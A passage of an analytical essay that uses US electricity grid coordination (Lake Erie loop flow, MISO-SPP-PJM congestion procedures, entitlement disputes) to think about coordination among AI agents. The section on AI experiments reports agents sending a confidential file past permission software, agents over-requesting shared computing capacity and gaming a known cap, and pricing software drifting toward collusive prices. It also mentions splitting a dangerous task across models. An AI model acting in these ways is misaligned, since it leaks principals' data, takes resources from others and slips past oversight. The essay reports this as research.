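In July 2009 FERC concluded that the traders had not broken any market rule or manipulated the market. They had declared every leg of each journey on a single electronic tag. One of them, Constellation, had asked PJM about the pricing and learned that PJM "had no issue with this". A trader at another firm, Silverhill, said "we only get paid to do the right thing", so he had taken the profit as a sign that the schedules were relieving congestion.

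The traders could not have predicted the loop flow either, because they would have needed to know the state of the whole network and everyone else's schedules. One firm had only a few employees, all with a background in finance. NYISO had far more information, but even at the end of June 2008 it could not show that the schedules had caused the change in flows.

Rainbow, another trading firm, used the long route a few times and then stopped, because it thought the profit came from mismatched rules rather than any real need for the power. Its caution did not stop the other firms. Similarly, a strict distributor cannot stop an order that four others will take.

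FERC's staff blamed the lack of coordination among the four operators around the lake, NYISO's change to its border price, and NYISO's slow forecasting. NYISO predicted each day's loop flow from the average of the previous 90 days, so its forecasts took months to fully reflect a lasting change.

#### How the operators fixed it

NYISO banned eight roundabout routes from 22 July 2008. FERC (2008) accepted the ban the next month, at first only until 18 November, and later made it indefinite. The ban is good evidence that a host should set the rules, since one operator ended the trades quickly with the regulator's approval. But it covered only the listed routes and could not prevent loop flow from other causes.

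NYISO also shortened its forecasting average from 90 days to 30. When the clockwise flow returned in 2009, NYISO reported no increase in the charge to customers and credited the new forecasts. So one side reduced the harm considerably just by improving its own rules, which supports the view that separate rulebooks can work.

FERC nevertheless ordered NYISO to develop a lasting solution with its neighbours and report within 180 days. The full solution took several years. According to NYISO's *Broader Regional Markets Informational Report and Request to Modify the Reporting Obligation* (2014), FERC accepted new border prices similar to PJM's in 2013, while the eight routes remained banned. NYISO's *Fourth Broader Regional Markets Informational Report* (2017) adds that devices for steering power were in use on all four lines between Ontario and Michigan from April 2012, and that New York and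 PJM began managing congestion jointly in January 2013. In 2015, the flow around the lake stayed within 200 MW of the schedule 76.6% of the time.

### Experiments with AI agents

Abdullah X's experiment with a confidential file, described earlier, used models from four developers: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. When no rule prohibited sending the file to the other organisation, the agent sent it in 0% of trials if keeping it inside earned 10 points, rising to 20.8% as that reward fell to 2 points. DeepSeek V3.2 made 18 of the 22 transfers that got past the simpler permission software, and the Google and OpenAI models made none.

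These results show that an agent's surroundings affect how safely it behaves. They do not show that agents can cause harm together while each follows its own rules, because only the planning agent acted, even when the study assigned different developers' models to different roles.

A second experiment in the same study comes closer. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each could see what all four tasks needed and how much they were worth, then made one request. If the requests came to more than 100, the system scaled them down in proportion.

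When each GPT-4.1 Mini agent was told to do the best for its own principal, the group's average efficiency score was 0.997. When each was told to maximise the welfare of the whole group, the score fell to 0.825. Some agents reasoned that serving the group justified asking for enough to cover the group's needs as well as their own.

Suppose the four tasks need 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. If every agent asks for what it needs, every task gets enough. If the agent that needs 10 asks for 100 instead, the requests total 190 and the system gives that agent about 53 units. The agent wastes about 43 of them, and the other three tasks get about half of what they need.

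All four agents used the same model, and the other models did not necessarily behave this way. Abdullah X found the effect only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a further study. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that agents will coordinate well just because their developers tell them to care about everyone.

Knowing a limit can also change what agents request. In another version of the experiment, the system capped every request at 30 units. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were working for the whole group, 2 out of 256 asked for exactly 30 when they did not know the limit, and 16 out of 256 did when they knew it. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero. A distributor that published its 20-litre exemption might similarly receive a few more orders for exactly 20 litres from agents that were not trying to avoid the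 check.

Abdullah X places the study among several others from 2026. Chen's *Institutional Red-Teaming* changes only the deployment rules and keeps the agents, their goals and the task the same. This can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the model. Li and colleagues, writing on "constraint drift", and Tallam, writing on authorisation, argue that a restriction has to remain in force as information and tasks pass from one agent to another. For example, the purchasing agent's privacy rule would still have to apply to the delivery postcode once it reached the haulier's agent and anyone the haulier dealt with.

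People can also cause this kind of harm on purpose, by dividing a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts and giving them to different models.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing software provides evidence from a real market. Suppose two distributors buy the same solvent for $3 a litre and each sells 1,000 litres a day at $4, making $1,000 a day. If one cuts its price to $3.80 and wins all the customers, it makes $1,600 a day until the other responds.

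If the rival takes a week to match the cut, the first distributor earns an extra $4,200 in the meantime. If the rival's software matches it within an hour, the first distributor earns only an extra $25. After that, both sell 1,000 litres at the lower price, and each makes $200 a day less than before. Software that tries out prices and keeps the profitable ones could learn that price cuts are unprofitable. Prices would then stay high even though the two programs never exchanged a message and each only carried out its assigned task. Competition law may not cover this, because firms that only respond to each other's public prices have not necessarily made an agreement.

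The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found a pattern like this among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. If the software had just been better at setting prices, a station should have gained by adopting it alone. The researchers could not see which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some.

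The petrol stations' software was much simpler than today's AI agents. Bisconti and colleagues cite simulated markets in which AI agents drifted towards prices above the competitive level without being told to. Simulations leave out much of what keeps real prices down, such as new sellers entering the market. They are therefore weaker evidence than the petrol study that the harm occurs, but better evidence that AI agents might cause it.

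### Are these single-agent failures in disguise?

A sceptic can reply that somebody made an ordinary mistake in each of these cases, and that the number of agents is irrelevant. NYISO set a bad price, the computing agents misread their instructions, and DeepSeek's model exploited a weak permission check. Better rules and testing on one side would have prevented all three.

Reid and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of failure by treating the faults of single agents as background and studying only what arises between agents. Bisconti and colleagues offer a more usable test. They define a systemic risk as one that arises from the interaction, makes the system less safe or accountable, and is invisible when each model is evaluated alone. The table applies that last condition and also shows whether anyone broke a rule.

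| Case | Did everyone follow the rules? | Could a test of one party alone have revealed the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale through the triangle | **Yes** | **No.** It depends on what East's line already carries |
| Lake Erie schedules | **Yes**, according to FERC | **Partly.** NYISO could have noticed its odd prices, but a trader could not have foreseen the flows |
| Confidential file | **No** | **Yes.** One agent made every decision |
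| Shared computing capacity | **Yes**, since no rule limited the requests | **Partly.** A test could reveal the excessive request, but not what it cost the others |
| Petrol prices | **Yes**, as far as anyone has shown | **No.** Margins rose only where the competitor used software too |

The sceptic is right about the confidential file and partly right about Lake Erie and the shared computing. The sceptic's argument is weaker for the triangle and the petrol stations, because the result would be the same even if every party followed its rules perfectly.

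Giving each party a broader rule, as the sceptic might propose, does not help if following the rule requires information that belongs to someone else. The seller in North would be willing to follow the rule "do not contribute to an overload anywhere", but could not do so without knowing how much East's line was carrying. Similarly, the sales agent cannot obey a rule against helping a buyer to collect 2,000 litres in small parcels unless it can see the other distributors' orders.

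Individual rules can still require a party to act on what it knows. FERC's staff accepted that a trader who knowingly ignored a large loop flow, and expected it to impose heavy costs on customers, might be guilty of recklessness. The staff cleared the traders partly because no operator had told them about a problem. An AI developer could likewise require its agents to stop when they receive a credible warning, without anyone else's agreement. But someone has to be able to see the harm and send the warning. On 20 June 2008, about six months after the loop flow around Lake Erie had changed direction, NYISO first told traders that it was investigating a link.

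## Can neighbours coordinate while each keeps its own rulebook?

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and two neighbours may disagree about who should. Grid operators have settled this in two ways. In the older method, a coordinator orders cuts in neighbouring areas. In the newer one, the neighbours compare their costs, and whichever can relieve the line at lower cost does so, while each operator keeps running its own market under its own rules.

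### Cuts that ignore cost

In the older method, transmission loading relief, reliability coordinators in the eastern grid order cuts with the help of a shared calculator. They can also direct the neighbours to change which power stations run.

In the triangle example, the 90 MW sale from North to South puts East's line 10 MW over its 100 MW limit. Only a third of the sale crosses that line, so the coordinator has to cut the sale by 30 MW to remove the overload. If the customer in South pays an extra $100 per megawatt-hour for replacement power at short notice, the cut costs $3,000 an hour. East's operator might have removed the overload for $2,000 by changing which of its own stations ran, but the calculator does not compare the two costs.

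The calculator also became less accurate in the 2000s, when many utilities joined large markets. It treats all the stations and customers in one control area as a single block. After several areas merge, it can't distinguish stations at opposite ends of the new area, although they may load a neighbour's line very differently. Trades inside a market also usually need no electronic tag. If North and South merged, the calculator might have no record of the 90 MW sale, even though 30 MW of it would still flow through East. The mergers helped each market manage its own lines, but they also made the old method worse at protecting neighbours' lines, which FERC's staff describe as an unintended effect.

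Loading relief is still used at borders where one side has no such market. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company next to MISO, was still using it in 2017. Potomac Economics, the independent firm that monitors MISO's markets, attributes excessive costs to this in its *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2017* (2017). The method can also go wrong inside a modern market. Milton (2026), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, describes a software error that distorted MISO's loading-relief limits on eight days. In one hour of 9 October 2025, the error caused MISO to cut 6,000 MW of wind power. The failure of two large power stations in the same hour made the problem worse. MISO's price at the SPP border reached about $200 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $50 in a simulation used to correct the prices.

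### Relief from the cheaper side

MISO and PJM began using the newer method, market-to-market coordination, in 2005. New York and PJM followed in 2013, and MISO and SPP in 2015. SPP, MISO and PJM manage hundreds of flowgates this way, according to *RTO Market Seams* by Pfeifenberger (2026) of the consultancy Brattle.

The operators first test which flowgates qualify. They use the shift factor, the share of a station's output that crosses a given line. For the station in North that sells to South, the shift factor on East's line is one third. Under MISO's agreements, a flowgate qualifies if any one of the neighbour's stations has a shift factor above 5%. It also qualifies if the neighbour causes more than 25% of the flow under the agreement with SPP, or more than 35% under the one with PJM. The agreement between New York and PJM, in the version filed by NYISO (2019), raises the 5% threshold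 to 7.5% for a flowgate with two monitored lines and 10% for one with three or more. Both operators must still agree to add a flowgate that passes.

When a qualifying flowgate reaches its limit, the operator responsible for it notifies the neighbour. (I call that operator the flowgate's "owner" below, although utilities own the lines.) Under the agreement between New York and PJM, the neighbour can accept or refuse, but must give a reason for refusing. The software then marks the flowgate as "Activated" or "Refused".

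The owner sends the amount of relief it wants, in megawatts, and its shadow price, which is the amount it would save if the flowgate's limit were one megawatt higher. In the triangle, East's operator wants 10 MW of relief and has a shadow price of $200, because each megawatt it takes off the line without help costs it $200 an hour.

The neighbour then enters the flowgate into its own dispatch software, as if it owned the line, and looks for relief that costs no more than the owner's shadow price. Suppose the neighbour runs a market covering both North and South, so its software can search every station in both areas. It finds one in South that costs only $13.33 per megawatt-hour more than the station in North. Shifting 3 MW of generation from North to South takes 1 MW off East's line, so each megawatt of relief costs $40. Removing the whole overload costs $400 an hour instead of $2,000. If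 the neighbour's relief had cost $250 per megawatt, it would have left East to relieve the line itself.

The operators exchange new figures every five minutes. As the neighbour uses up its cheapest options, its next megawatt of relief becomes more expensive. The owner needs less relief from its own stations, so its shadow price falls. Ideally, the two prices meet, so that another megawatt of relief would cost the same on either side. The operators settle the bill afterwards, based on shares of the line's capacity that they fixed in advance. Those shares do not affect which stations run.

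Very little of either rulebook has to change for this to work. The neighbour keeps its own market, stations' offers and software, and only has to accept a limit, a price and an amount from the other operator. The operators do not have to agree on how much an overload matters. According to MISO and PJM's *2022 MISO PJM Biennial Review of JOA Report* (2022), when an owner cannot bring its flowgate within the limit, the software applies a penalty price of $2,000 if the flowgate is MISO's and $1,000 if it is PJM's. If the neighbour can solve the problem for less, the owner may use the neighbour's price instead.

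### How well it worked between MISO and SPP

At the request of state regulators in the two regions, Potomac Economics evaluated the procedure in its *OMS-RSC Seams Study* (2020). The study covers June 2018 to May 2019, when congestion on the flowgates that MISO and SPP coordinated came to more than $150 million. The firm examined 46,058 five-minute intervals in which coordination was active on a flowgate and found a flawed relief request in 26% of them.

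| Flaw | Definition | Share of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Request too small | The owner's shadow price stayed more than $100 above the neighbour's over several intervals | 3.2% |
| Oscillation | The line went from overloaded to below its limit within ten minutes, or the shadow price swung from over $100 to zero and back | 3.6% |
| Unstable request | The request changed within five minutes by more than 10 MW or 3% of the line's limit, whichever was greater | 21.8% |

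The most common flaw, fluctuating requests, was also the least harmful. Some requests fluctuated because the neighbour had already given all the relief it could spare, and in those cases a steadier request would have gained little.

The other two flaws came largely from the formula for the request, which left out both sides' costs. The owner added the amount by which the line exceeded its limit to the relief the neighbour had already provided. Once the line was back at its limit, the owner also added a discretionary extra, typically 5% or 10% of the limit. Overloads averaged only 3%, so the owner could request less help during an overload than after it.

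In the triangle, the same formula can make the flow swing back and forth. The table assumes that the neighbour has plenty of cheap relief and that the extra is 10% of the limit.

| Interval | Flow on East's line | Relief requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 MW | 10 MW, to remove the excess |
| 2 | 100 MW | 20 MW: the 10 already provided plus an extra 10 |
| 3 | 90 MW | None, because the line is below its limit |
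| 4 | 110 MW | 10 MW again |

By the third interval the owner's shadow price has dropped to zero, so the neighbour stops helping and the overload returns. Both operators have followed the procedure throughout. The worst swings occurred where the owner had almost no relief of its own and the neighbour had plenty that was cheap and quick to provide, for instance from wind farms. About 95% of the oscillation was on SPP's flowgates, several of which MISO's wind farms affected heavily.

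#### What the flaws cost

Potomac Economics estimated that ideal requests would have reduced the value of congestion by $41.3 million over the year. About $10 million of that reduction was unachievable because each operator always works with figures that are five minutes old. Achieving the rest would have cut the cost of producing electricity by almost $4 million.

The two measures differ so much because the value of congestion is the shadow price multiplied by all the flow on the line. When the neighbour relieves East's line, the shadow price falls from $200 to $40, so the value of congestion on 100 MW falls by $16,000 an hour. Most of that is a change in who pays whom, and the actual saving in generating costs is only $1,600. By this measure, a procedure that went wrong in a quarter of its intervals still wasted little compared with the sums involved. The estimate is rough, since the firm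 had to infer the costs of SPP's stations from fuel prices and typical efficiencies.

Human delays cost about as much as the faulty formula. Some flowgates were never tested, others were tested late, and operators were slow to start coordinating on some that had qualified. The firm estimated that fixing these problems could cut congestion by $35.5 million a year. A new bottleneck can appear at any hour, but the staff who run the tests do not work around the clock.

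The test also selects some of the wrong flowgates. A small, expensive station with a shift factor of 6% can qualify a flowgate even if it can't provide useful relief. On three quarters of the coordinated flowgates, more than half of the possible relief came from stations below the 5% threshold. The firm recommended testing how much relief the neighbour could provide. Pfeifenberger describes a dispute over a flowgate in North Dakota, near a large cryptocurrency data centre. MISO says it cannot relieve the flowgate, but FERC sided with SPP because the flowgate had passed the agreed tests. MISO has since appealed in court.

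#### What changed afterwards

The procedure changed little between 2005 and 2020, and fixes since then have been uneven. In January 2018, MISO and SPP introduced software to reduce oscillation. It steadies the price sent to the neighbour by averaging earlier prices. They also improved the relief requests in 2020. MISO and PJM had still not adopted the software by February 2026. They explain in their *MISO-PJM JOA Biennial Review* (2026) that the swings on their border are minimal and that PJM had other priorities. They also put the better flowgate test on hold because neither they nor SPP had the staff to work on it, and they expected to resume no earlier than the last quarter of 2026.

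Newer congestion figures are high but hard to interpret. Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Markets* (2025) puts MISO's real-time congestion in 2024 at $1.8 billion. It gives five reasons why the figure was higher than necessary, including problems in defining and coordinating market-to-market flowgates. But that total covers MISO's whole network, including lines that no neighbour affects much. In autumn 2025, congestion reached $597.2 million, 52% more than a year earlier, but natural gas prices rose by a similar percentage, so the increase is poor evidence that coordination got worse.

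Market-to-market coordination takes each line owner's limits as given. It can find the cheapest way to stay within a limit, but it cannot correct one that is stricter than necessary. Cold air cools power lines and lets them carry more, for example, but line owners in MISO's north switch to their higher winter limits as late as 1 December. In the autumn figures, Milton found that one bottleneck produced $63 million of congestion in the two months before its limit rose, and that an earlier switch would have prevented nearly all of it.

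Pfeifenberger repeats most of the criticisms from 2020 and relies largely on the same evaluation, so his list adds little independent evidence. He also considers borders between organised markets generally more efficient than borders where companies must arrange every trade themselves. Overall, the record suggests that neighbours with separate rulebooks can coordinate tolerably well, but are slow to fix a procedure's flaws once it works well enough.

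### Leaving the border to traders

Market-to-market coordination deals with overloaded lines. Some operators added coordinated transaction scheduling to improve ordinary trade across a border. A trader states the price difference at which it would move power from one market to the other. The operators compare their price forecasts and accept the trades that look worthwhile, in 15-minute blocks. New York and PJM started this in 2014, New York and New England in 2015, and PJM and MISO in 2017.

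Pfeifenberger concludes that it "is not working". The operators fix the trades at least 75 minutes ahead. In 2023, the real-time price difference between PJM and MISO changed direction 61 times a day, or about every 24 minutes, so by the time the power flowed, a trade could easily be sending it from the higher-priced market to the lower-priced one. Traders also had to pay for transmission, which discouraged them from bidding.

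That year, prices in PJM and MISO differed by more than $5 per megawatt-hour in 3,331 hours, and in 1,519 of those hours power flowed from the expensive market to the cheap one. Between PJM and New York, power flowed the wrong way in 1,641 of 4,218 such hours. The new scheduling, which is optional on both borders, failed to fix the problem. The figures include trades that did not use it, so they do not show that it caused the wrong-way flows.

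Pfeifenberger instead favours having the operators set the flow across the border themselves every five minutes, using whatever capacity private trades leave. Transmission developers who stand to gain helped pay for some of his earlier work on the idea, but PJM's own market monitor has recommended it every year since 2014. The operators would not need to merge. In simulations by New England's operator, neighbours that shared only information about their overloaded flowgates and the power stations next in line to change output achieved 99% of the benefit of full joint operation. SPP planned to design its own version in 2026.

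### What AI agents would need

The grid procedure depends on a shared quantity both sides can measure, a price or ranking that determines who gives way, fast messaging, and a small number of parties who know each other. AI agents have some of these.

Neighbouring agents share many measurable resources, such as computing capacity, the number of requests a website can handle, and a haulier's delivery slots. Litres of solvent are measurable too, but nobody tracks the total when a buyer splits its orders among five distributors. Some harms can't be measured in units, such as the privacy a customer loses when the purchasing agent gives a haulier the delivery postcode.

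Prices can settle some of these conflicts. An agent can work out that waiting an hour for computing capacity would cost its principal $5 and let a more urgent task go ahead. Safety rules should not be for sale this way, because a dangerous buyer may be willing to pay the most. A better approach may be that of the grid operators, who treat the line's limit as fixed and use the price to decide who will do the work of respecting it. Similarly, the manufacturer and the distributor could treat the end-use check as fixed and compare what it would cost each of them to carry it out. If the manufacturer can get a certificate for $30 and an investigation by the distributor's staff would cost $150, the manufacturer should get the certificate.

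The comparison with the grid does not extend to penalty prices. At $1,000 or $2,000 per megawatt, the operators' software in effect stops looking for relief and accepts some overload. That may be sensible for a line that can run hot for a few minutes, but a developer would not want to set a price at which its rule on chemical weapons could be broken. Where money is unsuitable, the companies could agree on a ranking instead, such as safety checks first, then delivery dates, then discounts.

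Sharing prices also creates a risk of collusion that grid operators largely avoid. MISO and SPP can safely tell each other their costs because they run markets in different regions and do not compete to sell electricity. But if the agents of five rival distributors exchanged costs every few minutes, the distributors could learn to keep prices high, and competition authorities might treat the exchange as evidence of collusion. Instead, a marketplace could collect the figures and tell each distributor only whether to give way.

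Agents can already send each other messages within seconds, and the web has had a crude way to ask callers to slow down for years. A server that receives too many requests can answer with error code 429 and tell the caller how long to wait. The risk is the same oscillation that MISO and SPP experienced. If a busy website tells a thousand agents to wait 60 seconds, they may all return at once. Programmers commonly avoid this by having each caller wait a slightly different, random time. New York and PJM use another remedy for the devices that steer power between them. They ignore deviations of up to 50 MW and normally make no more than 20 adjustments per device per day, to make the equipment last. Agents could likewise ignore small changes and limit how often they revise a request.

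A person first has to notice that five distributors share a problem, choose a limit and persuade the others to respect it, and faster messages will not help with those decisions. On the grid, slow testing wasted about as much as the flawed requests did, even though MISO and SPP had full-time staff and a signed contract.

The last condition, a few parties who know each other, holds only for some agents. MISO runs this procedure with only two neighbours. A marketplace with registered companies, or a manufacturer with a standing supply contract, could come close. On the open internet, an agent may not know who is using the shared resource or whom to ask. Larger numbers also weaken the incentive to help, because a single neighbour of East's line knows that its help matters, while each of a hundred can wait for another to give way.

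### What a request for restraint could contain

Neither A2A nor MCP, the two agent protocols described earlier, has a standard message for asking another agent to hold back for a stated reason. The grid offers a template for such a message, and the last column of the table applies it to the manufacturer that splits its solvent order into 20-litre parcels, at the point where the distributor's agent has noticed the pattern.

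| Part of the message | Between grid operators | From the distributor's agent to the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A known operator, over an established data link | A signed message from the distributor |
| Shared limit | The flowgate's limit | 20 litres per buyer without an end-use check |
| Current level | Flow on the line | 60 litres ordered so far |
| Restraint wanted | Megawatts of relief | No more small orders until someone completes the check |
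| Cost to the sender of acting alone | Shadow price | $150 and two days of staff time |
| Duration | Five minutes, then new figures | 48 hours |
| Possible replies | Accept, or refuse with a reason | Accept, offer a certificate, or refuse with a reason |

The reply should also say what will happen later. Potomac Economics proposed, as one long-term repair for the grid, that the neighbour tell the owner how much relief it was providing and at what cost. If the neighbour was holding 8 MW off a 100 MW line at $50 per megawatt, the owner would keep its own flow to 92 MW unless using the last 8 MW was worth more than $50 per megawatt. That would leave room for the neighbour's 8 MW to come back. A purchasing agent could similarly reply that it was holding back 97 orders and would place them on Monday. The distributor would then know how long it had to finish the check.

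A2A could carry such a message as an extension, and its "rejected" state could signal a refusal. But the message would have no authority by itself, because under the developers' published rules a request from an outsider's agent is only information to weigh. Each company would therefore have to add a rule to its own rulebook, telling its agent in advance which of the other's requests to honour. The manufacturer's rule could be narrow. For example, it might let the agent delay an order by up to two days when a known supplier asks, but not cancel the order or reveal the customer's name.

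### Where the grid is a poor guide

Safety measures are less interchangeable than megawatts of relief on the grid, which are equally good whichever side provides them. A haulier's check of the delivery address does not replace a distributor's check of the end use, even if it is cheaper. A grid operator that turns down the wrong station can turn it up again, but an agent cannot take back a customer's name it has disclosed. A method that approaches the right answer by trial and error every five minutes is therefore unsuitable for decisions that cannot be undone.

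Grid operators also agree on what counts as a problem. MISO and SPP both want to prevent overloaded lines, wherever they are, because a failure could spread to their own network. The manufacturer, however, may see nothing wrong with 100 small orders and regard the end-use check as the distributor's concern. The distributor then has to give the manufacturer a reason to cooperate, such as a discount or the threat of refusing future orders.

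The most serious difference is that some agents will work for people who want the harm to happen. An AI agent may have to negotiate with a fraudster's agent without knowing it. The grid has no close counterpart to this. Saboteurs and hackers attack power networks, but operators do not have to exchange prices with them or ask them for relief. Even the traders around Lake Erie declared their routes openly and wanted only profit.

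Such an agent could misuse every part of the message in the table. It could promise to hold back its orders and then place them through another account. A competitor could invent an overload to make a rival's agent wait. Sharing honest information is also risky. Grid operators tell each other their limits so that the neighbour can stay within them, but a buyer who learns that the check starts above 20 litres also learns how to avoid it. The distributor could tell unknown buyers only that it needs a check, and share the limit, the current total and the cost only with customers who have a contract. This would make dealing with strangers safer, but the two sides would have too little information to find the cheaper solution.

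## Who is entitled to what, and who pays?

When a line is overloaded, neighbouring grid operators can let whichever of them can relieve it more cheaply do so, because they have agreed in advance who will pay. Each has a firm flow entitlement on the other's flowgates, which is the amount of power it may send across them before it owes payment. Companies that run AI agents have no such entitlements, so when their agents cause a loss together, the companies have to argue afterwards about who was entitled to do what, under laws that mostly predate these agents.

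### How an entitlement divides the bill

After an overload, the operators compare the neighbour's actual flow with its entitlement. The agreement between MISO and PJM has two formulas for the payment, simplified here:

- If the flow is above the entitlement, the neighbour pays the flowgate's owner (flow − entitlement) × the owner's shadow price.
- If the flow is below the entitlement, the owner pays the neighbour (entitlement − flow) × the neighbour's shadow price.

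In the triangle example, the neighbour's sale put 30 MW on East's line. The neighbour then removed 10 MW, at a cost of $400 an hour. Its flow is now 20 MW, and both shadow prices are $40. If its entitlement is 15 MW, it is 5 MW over and pays East $200 an hour. If its entitlement is 25 MW, it is 5 MW under and receives $200 an hour.

| Neighbour's entitlement | Payment per hour | Neighbour's total cost | East's total cost |
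|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW | Neighbour pays $200 | $600 | East gains $200 |
| 20 MW | None | $400 | $0 |
| 25 MW | East pays $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 30 MW | East pays $400 | $0 | $400 |

The physical facts are the same in every row because entitlements do not affect which power stations run in real time. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will put a resource to the same use whoever holds the right to it, and the right determines only who pays.

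The formulas also give the neighbour a reason to help. If it had an entitlement of 15 MW and provided no relief, its flow would stay at 30 MW and East's shadow price at $200, so it would owe $3,000 an hour, whereas helping costs it $600.

Entitlements matter more on the day before delivery, when each operator plans to stay within its entitlement on the other's flowgates and the flowgate's owner plans to use only the rest. An operator that expects to need more can ask to borrow some of the other's share, up to an hour before the other market's deadline for offers. It pays the lender's shadow price for each megawatt it borrows. The operators also apply the entitlements when they sell customers financial protection against congestion costs, so customers have paid for protection that depends on these shares.

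### Shares based on the grid of 2004

*Freeze Date Project Update* (Beihl, 2023) explains that power stations and transmission reservations that existed on 1 April 2004 get higher priority than later ones. Firm transfers between the old control areas are frozen at their levels from that time. This was meant to preserve the rights that utilities had before the markets opened.

Three large utility groups, Exelon, American Electric Power and Ameren, objected to the method because the operators were dividing even the spare capacity by past use. They argued that one operator could hold capacity that none of its customers had requested while the other turned customers away. FERC's *Order on Clarification and Denying Rehearing* (2004) rejected the objection, reasoning that without such shares the operators could sell the same capacity twice. The operators had also begun to lend each other unused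 shares, and nobody had shown that a customer was ultimately refused service when capacity was available. FERC told the operators to include any such refusals in the progress reports they filed every 60 days.

More than twenty years later, the shares are still based on 2004 flows. In their February 2026 review, MISO and PJM call the freeze date "a compromise solution" and say that the network and how it is operated and planned have since changed in ways the compromise did not account for. The review lists a new method as still under negotiation.

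The operators have missed several targets. MISO and PJM (2022) planned to file a solution with FERC in the second quarter of 2023 and to introduce a later phase as soon as June 2024. At the time, they were choosing between the working group's proposal, a version modified by MISO and an approach from MISO's market monitor. A year later, the working group and MISO still had competing proposals. RTO Insider's headline, *RTOs Continue Glacial Pace at Replacing 'Freeze Date'*, describes the pace fairly.

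Agreement is hard because every change leaves one side worse off. Suppose a flowgate is congested for 500 hours a year at a shadow price of $40. Moving 10 MW of entitlement from one operator to the other would shift $200,000 a year between their customers. Real-time dispatch stays the same, so it yields no savings that the winner could use to compensate the loser.

A related set of limits determines how much of a market's flow counts as firm, which operators cut last in an emergency. MISO and PJM (2019) reported that neighbours without markets objected to a plan to count more of the markets' flow as firm. The plan would have left less non-firm flow to cut first, so these neighbours might have had to cut more of their own firm deliveries. One possible remedy was to cut part of the markets' firm flow earlier.

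The latest idea is to replace the snapshot with live data. The eastern grid's shared calculator can now sort flows by priority in real time. Under a proposal described by PJM (2025), the operators would base the payment on the total non-firm flow that worsens congestion on a flowgate, counting only sources that send at least 5% of their power across it. But the current entitlements include smaller effects, so a fair comparison required more detailed data, which the working group received only in March 2026.

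In June, Fisher and Moran expected the operators' council to vote on a direction around August (*Freeze Date Project Update*, 2026). On 5 August, PJM's *Interregional Coordination Update* (2026) reported that the working group had spent its July meeting on a "guardrail approach" to entitlements and was still discussing how it would work. The name suggests limits on how far anyone's share could change, which would make the reform easier to accept but would also slow the correction of old shares.

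### Power through a neighbour's system

MISO and SPP had a more basic disagreement about whether MISO had a right to use SPP's network at all. In 2011 Entergy Arkansas, a utility bordering both regions, said it preferred to join MISO. Its direct connection to MISO was small, so MISO would have to rely on other networks, including SPP's, to deliver much of the expected savings.

MISO believed that Section 5.2 of its agreement with SPP already gave it permission. The section said that if both operators had contract paths "to the same entity", each could use their combined capacity. A contract path is a route that an operator may use because it has a physical or contractual connection. MISO argued that both would still have paths to Entergy Arkansas after it joined MISO. SPP replied that an operator cannot have a contract path to part of itself, so the section would stop applying.

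FERC sided with MISO in 2011 and again in 2012, relying on the only previous use of the clause. When MISO's own path to Entergy Arkansas was out of service, MISO had used SPP's path to reach customers of Ameren, a MISO member, on Entergy's system. But Entergy Arkansas was outside both regions at the time, so both readings allowed the delivery. Williams (2013), writing for the federal appeals court in *Southwest Power Pool, Inc. v. FERC*, called this evidence neutral. FERC had also refused to consider a statement by SPP's chief negotiator and the industry's definitions of "contract path". On 3 December 2013 the court cancelled FERC's orders and sent the case back, without deciding which reading was right.

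The integration went ahead 16 days later. SPP complained that MISO was using SPP's system every day without reserving capacity or paying. According to a later FERC order, SPP tried to charge MISO under a service agreement, and MISO objected that this contradicted their contract.

The companies settled in October 2015, and FERC (2016) approved the settlement the following January. MISO agreed to pay SPP and several other neighbours, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Southern Company's utilities, for past and future use of their systems. MISO has its own contract path for 1,000 MW between its northern and southern parts. It may send up to 3,000 MW south or 2,500 MW north, and pays for the capacity above 1,000 MW.

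Each side then had to divide the money internally. MISO's members were still negotiating who would pay, and SPP had no rule for distributing the payments. Tony Clark, a FERC commissioner, supported the settlement but pointed out that its limits could affect future users of MISO's market who had not signed it. He thought neither they nor FERC should face an especially high legal barrier to challenging it.

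Contracts between companies with AI agents could fail in the same way when the companies change. Suppose the distributor gives "the buyer's agents" priority in its ordering system when the manufacturer has only one agent. A larger group then acquires the manufacturer and sends orders from 200 agents through the same account. The contract should say whether the priority extends to new affiliates, and up to what volume. MISO and SPP took about five years to settle a similar question, and electricity flowed for two of those years before they agreed on a price.

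### Charging twice for the same congestion

A power station can stand in one grid operator's region but belong to another's market, an arrangement called a pseudo-tie. As more stations in MISO's region joined PJM's market through pseudo-ties, both operators charged for the same congestion. MISO charged each station for congestion between its site and the border. PJM also counted the station's flow as its own, so the flow affected the payments between the operators and the price PJM paid the station.

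Suppose MISO owns the line and PJM is the neighbour in the triangle, with a flow of 20 MW and an entitlement of 15 MW. Six of the 20 MW come from a station that is in MISO's region but assigned to PJM. MISO charges the station $240 an hour for those 6 MW, and PJM pays MISO $200 for exceeding its entitlement by 5 MW.

Since August 2018, the settlement formula has subtracted the part of the flow between such a station and the border. In the example, PJM's flow for payment purposes falls to 14 MW, which is 1 MW below its entitlement, so MISO pays PJM $40. MISO goes from receiving $200 to paying $40, a difference of $240, which is the amount it had been collecting twice. The amended agreement also requires the operators to account for these stations in their day-ahead markets. Potomac Economics (2018) agreed that the double counting was real but protested the proposed fix.

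Agents that act for another company could cause similar confusion. If the manufacturer orders through a procurement service, the distributor might count the same 20 litres against both the manufacturer's exemption and the service's. Or it might count them against neither, if its sales staff and the service each assume the other is tracking the total. The two sides need to agree on whose order it is before they set a limit.

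### Lines that serve both sides

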